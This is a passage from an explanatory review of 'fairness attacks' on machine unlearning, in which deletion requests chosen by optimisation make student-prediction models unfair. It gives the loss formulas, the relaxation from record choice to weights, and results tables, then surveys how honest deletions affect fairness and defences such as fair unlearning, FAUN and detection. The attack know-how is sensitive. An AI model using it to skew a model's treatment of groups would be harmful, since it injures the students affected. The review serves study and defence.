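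The AEOD counts yes-or-no predictions, so it gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. L_fair uses the model's raw scores f(x) instead:

L_fair = ( (1/n₁n₂) Σ |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| )²

The sum covers every pair of students, one from each group, with the same true outcome, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Raising L_fair pushes apart the scores of, for example, men and women who all passed. A second version squares each pair's difference before summing, to measure whether the model treats similar individuals alike. Maximising that version also widened the gap between groups, though less efficiently.

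A hundred candidate records allow about 10³⁰ different requests, far too many to try. As in the attack on reasoning models, the attacker therefore replaces the yes-or-no choice for each record zₚ with a weight wₚ between 0 and 1. If the provider unlearns with a single gradient step of size τ, the new weights of the model are

θ′ = θ + τ Σ wₚ ∇L(zₚ; θ)

The attacker improves the weights wₚ in 30 steps from each of four random starting points and keeps the best result.

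An earlier paper by some of the same researchers gives a clearer account of how to get back to whole records. Zhao, Qian and colleagues, in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, pass each weight through a steep curve,

1 / (1 + exp(−φ(2w − 1)))

which pushes it towards 0 or 1. With φ = 10, a weight of 0.8 counts as 0.998 and a weight of 0.2 as 0.002. The attacker then requests the deletion of every record whose weight is at least 0.5.

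Qian and colleagues also consider partial deletion, in which a student has some information, such as their race, removed from their record. In the attack, however, the provider replaces a student's features x with x − δ, where δ is a small change the attacker has calculated. This looks more like a correction than a deletion, and a provider could reasonably ask for evidence that the new values are true.

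### How far the gap widened

The experiments used three public datasets. The Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD) covers 21,562 students after cleaning, Student Performance covers 649 school pupils, and xAPI-Edu-Data covers 480 users of an online learning system. Qian and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and two small neural networks, one with a single hidden layer and the other with two, on each dataset.

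They report the result as an "increment ratio". Deleting whole records gave a ratio of about 2.1 for logistic regression on Student Performance. Random deletions gave ratios below 0.1, whether they came from all students, only the larger group or only the smaller group. Partial deletion with a 20% budget gave a ratio of about 2.0 for logistic regression on OULAD.

The ratio almost certainly means the increase in the AEOD divided by its starting value. If it meant the new AEOD divided by the old one, random deletions would have removed over 90% of the unfairness. On the first reading, the AEOD rose from 0.036 to about 0.11 on Student Performance, and from 0.108 to about 0.32 on OULAD. The ratios are nearly the same, but the increase on OULAD is almost three times as large and much more worrying. The Student Performance figure was also measured on few students. If a test set contained 20 boys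 with low grades, changing the prediction for one of them would move the AEOD by 0.025.

The next table shows whether accuracy held up when the attacker deleted whole records.

| Dataset and model | Starting AEOD | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD, logistic regression | 0.108 | 74.9% | 78.0% |
| OULAD, one hidden layer | 0.056 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| OULAD, two hidden layers | 0.045 | 84.7% | 80.3% |
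| Student Performance, logistic regression | 0.036 | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| Student Performance, one hidden layer | 0.043 | 92.5% | 91.1% |
| Student Performance, two hidden layers | 0.035 | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| xAPI-Edu-Data, logistic regression | 0.052 | 82.6% | 76.0% |
| xAPI-Edu-Data, one hidden layer | 0.047 | 84.6% | 80.8% |
| xAPI-Edu-Data, two hidden layers | 0.041 | 82.3% | 81.1% |

Qian and colleagues call the effect on accuracy minimal, which is fair for Student Performance, but a provider would probably notice a loss of six or seven points on the other two datasets. The best evidence that the attack could stay hidden is partial deletion on OULAD with logistic regression, where accuracy was 78.6% with a 15% budget and 77.0% with 25%, both higher than before the attack. These figures need some caution because four of the nine partial-deletion results for xAPI-Edu-Data are identical to those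 for OULAD, down to the standard errors, which suggests a copying mistake.

The attack also widened the gap for two other characteristics in OULAD, poverty and disability. On Student Performance, it worked against all four unlearning methods tested: a first-order update, a second-order update, SISA and unrolling SGD. Unrolling SGD adds the deleted records' gradients, calculated at the initial weights, to the model's final weights. SISA is exact, so better unlearning would not solve the problem, because the attacker has chosen a retain set that produces an unfair model.

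Requests prepared on one model also worked on others. On OULAD, changes optimised for logistic regression gave increment ratios of about 1.14 and 1.19 on the two neural networks. That would raise AEOD from 0.056 to about 0.12 on the first network and from 0.045 to about 0.10 on the second. The attack loses much of its strength when transferred to these models, but it still roughly doubles the gap.

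### Who could make such requests

An attacker who cannot see the model still needs the other students' records, or very similar ones, to calculate L_fair. As in other attacks that select genuine records, the attacker also needs the right to delete the selected records. A school that supplies data to a shared platform comes closer to meeting both conditions.

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* gives the example of a guild of romance authors who vote on whether to withdraw all their books from a language model's training data. Such a group could unintentionally change how the model treats its members or everyone else. The same paper cites a method by Surve and Pradhan for finding the training records that contribute most to a model's unfairness. They designed it to explain unfair models, but an attacker could presumably use it to find the records that keep a model fair.

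There are few educational unlearning systems to attack so far. *Machine Unlearning for Responsible and Adaptive AI in Education* (2025), a review of 42 studies, describes unlearning as largely unexplored in education, although *The Right To Be Forgotten and Educational Data Mining*, by Hutt, Das and Baker, discusses what deletion rules could mean for research on student data.

### What honest deletions do to fairness

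Ordinary deletion requests usually seem to have little effect on fairness. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, trained small neural networks on three datasets used to predict different outcomes: income (Adult), whether bank customers will open a deposit account (Bank), and whether criminal defendants will reoffend (COMPAS). When they deleted 1% to 20% of the records at random, four measures of fairness showed no clear trend.

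They then deleted half of one group, such as half of the women. After full retraining, fairness changed only slightly and accuracy changed by less than five points. In nine of ten tests, SISA was fairer than retraining on one measure, the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. But this version of SISA puts people likely to request deletion in the same shards, which requires knowing in advance who they are.

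Zhao and colleagues got a different result on COMPAS, where the gap between groups widened as they randomly deleted more of the white defendants, who are the minority in that dataset. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, found the opposite on Adult, where deleting minority records made ordinary models fairer. They suggest that a model can generalise better without some records, especially outliers. It is therefore hard to predict from the group alone whether deletions will widen or narrow the gap. Random deletions from a single group also had little effect in Qian and colleagues' tests, so most of the attack's power comes from choosing particular people within the groups.

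Oesterling and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If deletions make a model worse for one group, more people in that group have a reason to leave, and their departure makes the model worse for the group again.

Skewed requests could matter more in models that combine text and images. Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, imagine that most requests come from rich older people. As the model forgets them, it may start to associate old age with lower wealth. Leaving age out of the text does not prevent this, because the model can infer it from the photographs. To measure the effect, they built FAIRGET, a benchmark with 4,000 invented people, 40,000 images and about 225,000 questions and answers. A model learns about half of these people, unlearns a deliberately unbalanced group of them, and then answers questions about the other half. It has never seen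 the other half, so any bias in its answers cannot come from remembering individuals.

Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, report a much larger shift, but their test is easy to misread. They used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to sort faces into young women, young men, old women and old men. After they removed "young woman" from the classifier, accuracy rose by 61 to 71 percentage points on old women and by less than one point on young men. CLIP represents women of different ages as more alike than men and women of the same age, so the classifier labelled young women's faces "old woman".

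The gap between the best and worst groups also widened, from 0.73 to 0.97 in one model. But the worst group was now young women, whose accuracy had to be zero because their label no longer existed. The old women's accuracy rose because the smallest model had recognised only about 26% of them before and no longer had a competing female label. The experiment shows where predictions go when a category disappears, but it shows little about deleting people's records, because none of the three methods removed any training data.

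### Unlearning that keeps a model fair

A provider can train a model to be fair in the first place, by minimising

L + γ L_fair

where γ sets how much fairness counts. Oesterling and colleagues use this approach, and their L_fair is nearly the same as the attacker's. The main difference is that they keep the sign of each difference in scores, so a man who scores above a woman can offset another who scores below one.

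Most fast unlearning methods cannot handle this loss because they assume it is a sum of separate terms, one per record, and that deleting a record removes only its own term. L_fair compares each student with every student in the other group who had the same outcome, so one deletion changes many comparisons. Oesterling and colleagues calculate the gradient of the fairness term with and without the deleted record, include the difference in an update that uses the inverse Hessian, and hide the remaining error with noise, as in certified removal. Their method was 2 to 20 times as fast as retraining.

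They prove that

AEOD(unlearned model) ≤ AEOD(retrained model) + c

where c shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. In tests with logistic regression on COMPAS, Adult and a survey of high school students, their method stayed close to a model retrained with the same fairness term, even when all the deletions came from one racial group. The results became unstable on Adult when deletions reached 10% of the data, which was almost the entire minority group. With so few people left, the model cannot estimate how it treats them.

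The guarantee is only as good as the retrained model, which an attacker influences by choosing which data remains. Still, a provider who minimises L_fair after every deletion works directly against an attacker who tries to raise it. Neither paper tests the two methods against each other, and an attacker who knew about the fairness term could account for it when choosing records.

This defence also requires the provider to know each person's group. Orsingher and colleagues consider that highly impractical at the time of a deletion, and their method, FAUN, doesn't need this information. FAUN finds the direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes the people to be forgotten from everyone else, and removes from it the parts that mostly reflect their shared group. It then trains the model to answer questions about retained people correctly even when that direction is added to its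 activity. The table compares FAUN with SimNPO on FAIRGET. The bias score measures how much the model's answers depend on characteristics such as age, and 0 is ideal.

| Method | Correct answers about forgotten people | Correct answers about retained people | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 42.31 | 60.51 | 25.19 |
| FAUN | 41.97 | 63.84 | 6.35 |

FAUN was much less biased at almost the same level of forgetting. The requests in this benchmark were unbalanced but not designed to defeat FAUN. An attacker could try to spread the harmful deletions across groups, so that the people whose data was deleted had no obvious feature in common.

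Fair unlearning methods now exist for several other kinds of model. FairSISA (Kadhe and colleagues, 2023) makes language models fairer by adjusting the combined output of SISA's constituent models. *GUIC* (Wang, Liu and Zhang) combines certified unlearning for graphs with fairness guarantees for similar individuals. *Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples* (2024) uses hypothetical variants of records to reduce the bias that selective deletion causes.

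### Noticing the attack and responding to it

Average accuracy is a poor way to detect a fairness attack, and the invented example shows that accuracy within each group can miss one too. A provider has to compare the groups' error rates separately for each true outcome. Privacy checks can't replace this comparison. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Private Training in Educational Prediction Beyond Utility and Privacy Audit* that a student model trained to protect privacy can perform well overall and reveal little to a membership attack, yet still spread its errors unevenly. A provider who adopts private training to stop the attacks on deleted records could therefore make its model unfair even without an attacker.

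Small groups make the comparison unreliable. With 50 students per group and outcome, as in the example, chance would typically shift each gap by six or seven percentage points. The provider could not tell the original gap of 4 points from no gap, though a gap of 16 points would stand out. Testing for several characteristics, and for combinations such as disabled women, leaves even fewer people in each comparison.

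To detect an attack, the provider also needs to know who belongs to which group. Many organisations do not collect data on race or disability, and students may ask for those details to be removed, as in Qian and colleagues' example of partial deletion. Each request is reasonable, but together they leave the provider without the information it needs. A separate test set of volunteers who agree to share these details would be safer, if the volunteers resemble the people the model is used on.

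A higher AEOD may also indicate other weaknesses. In experiments on image classifiers, *Fairness and Robustness in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that models with larger fairness gaps were more sensitive to adversarial attacks. This correlation doesn't show that a fairness attack would make a model more sensitive to them.

Detecting the attack does not give the provider a clear right to refuse the requests. Zhao and colleagues call the right to deletion unconditional, and although the GDPR lists exceptions, none is specifically about keeping a model fair. The regulation also allows an organisation to refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, if it can prove they are. That would be difficult when each request concerns one genuine record and comes from the person it describes.

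The provider can instead delete the records and repair the model before releasing it. It could retrain with a fairness term, give more weight to the remaining members of the disadvantaged group, or collect new data from people like those who left. It could also set a different pass threshold for each group. This needs no retraining, but the provider would have to know every student's group when making a prediction, and treating students differently by group could break discrimination law in some places.
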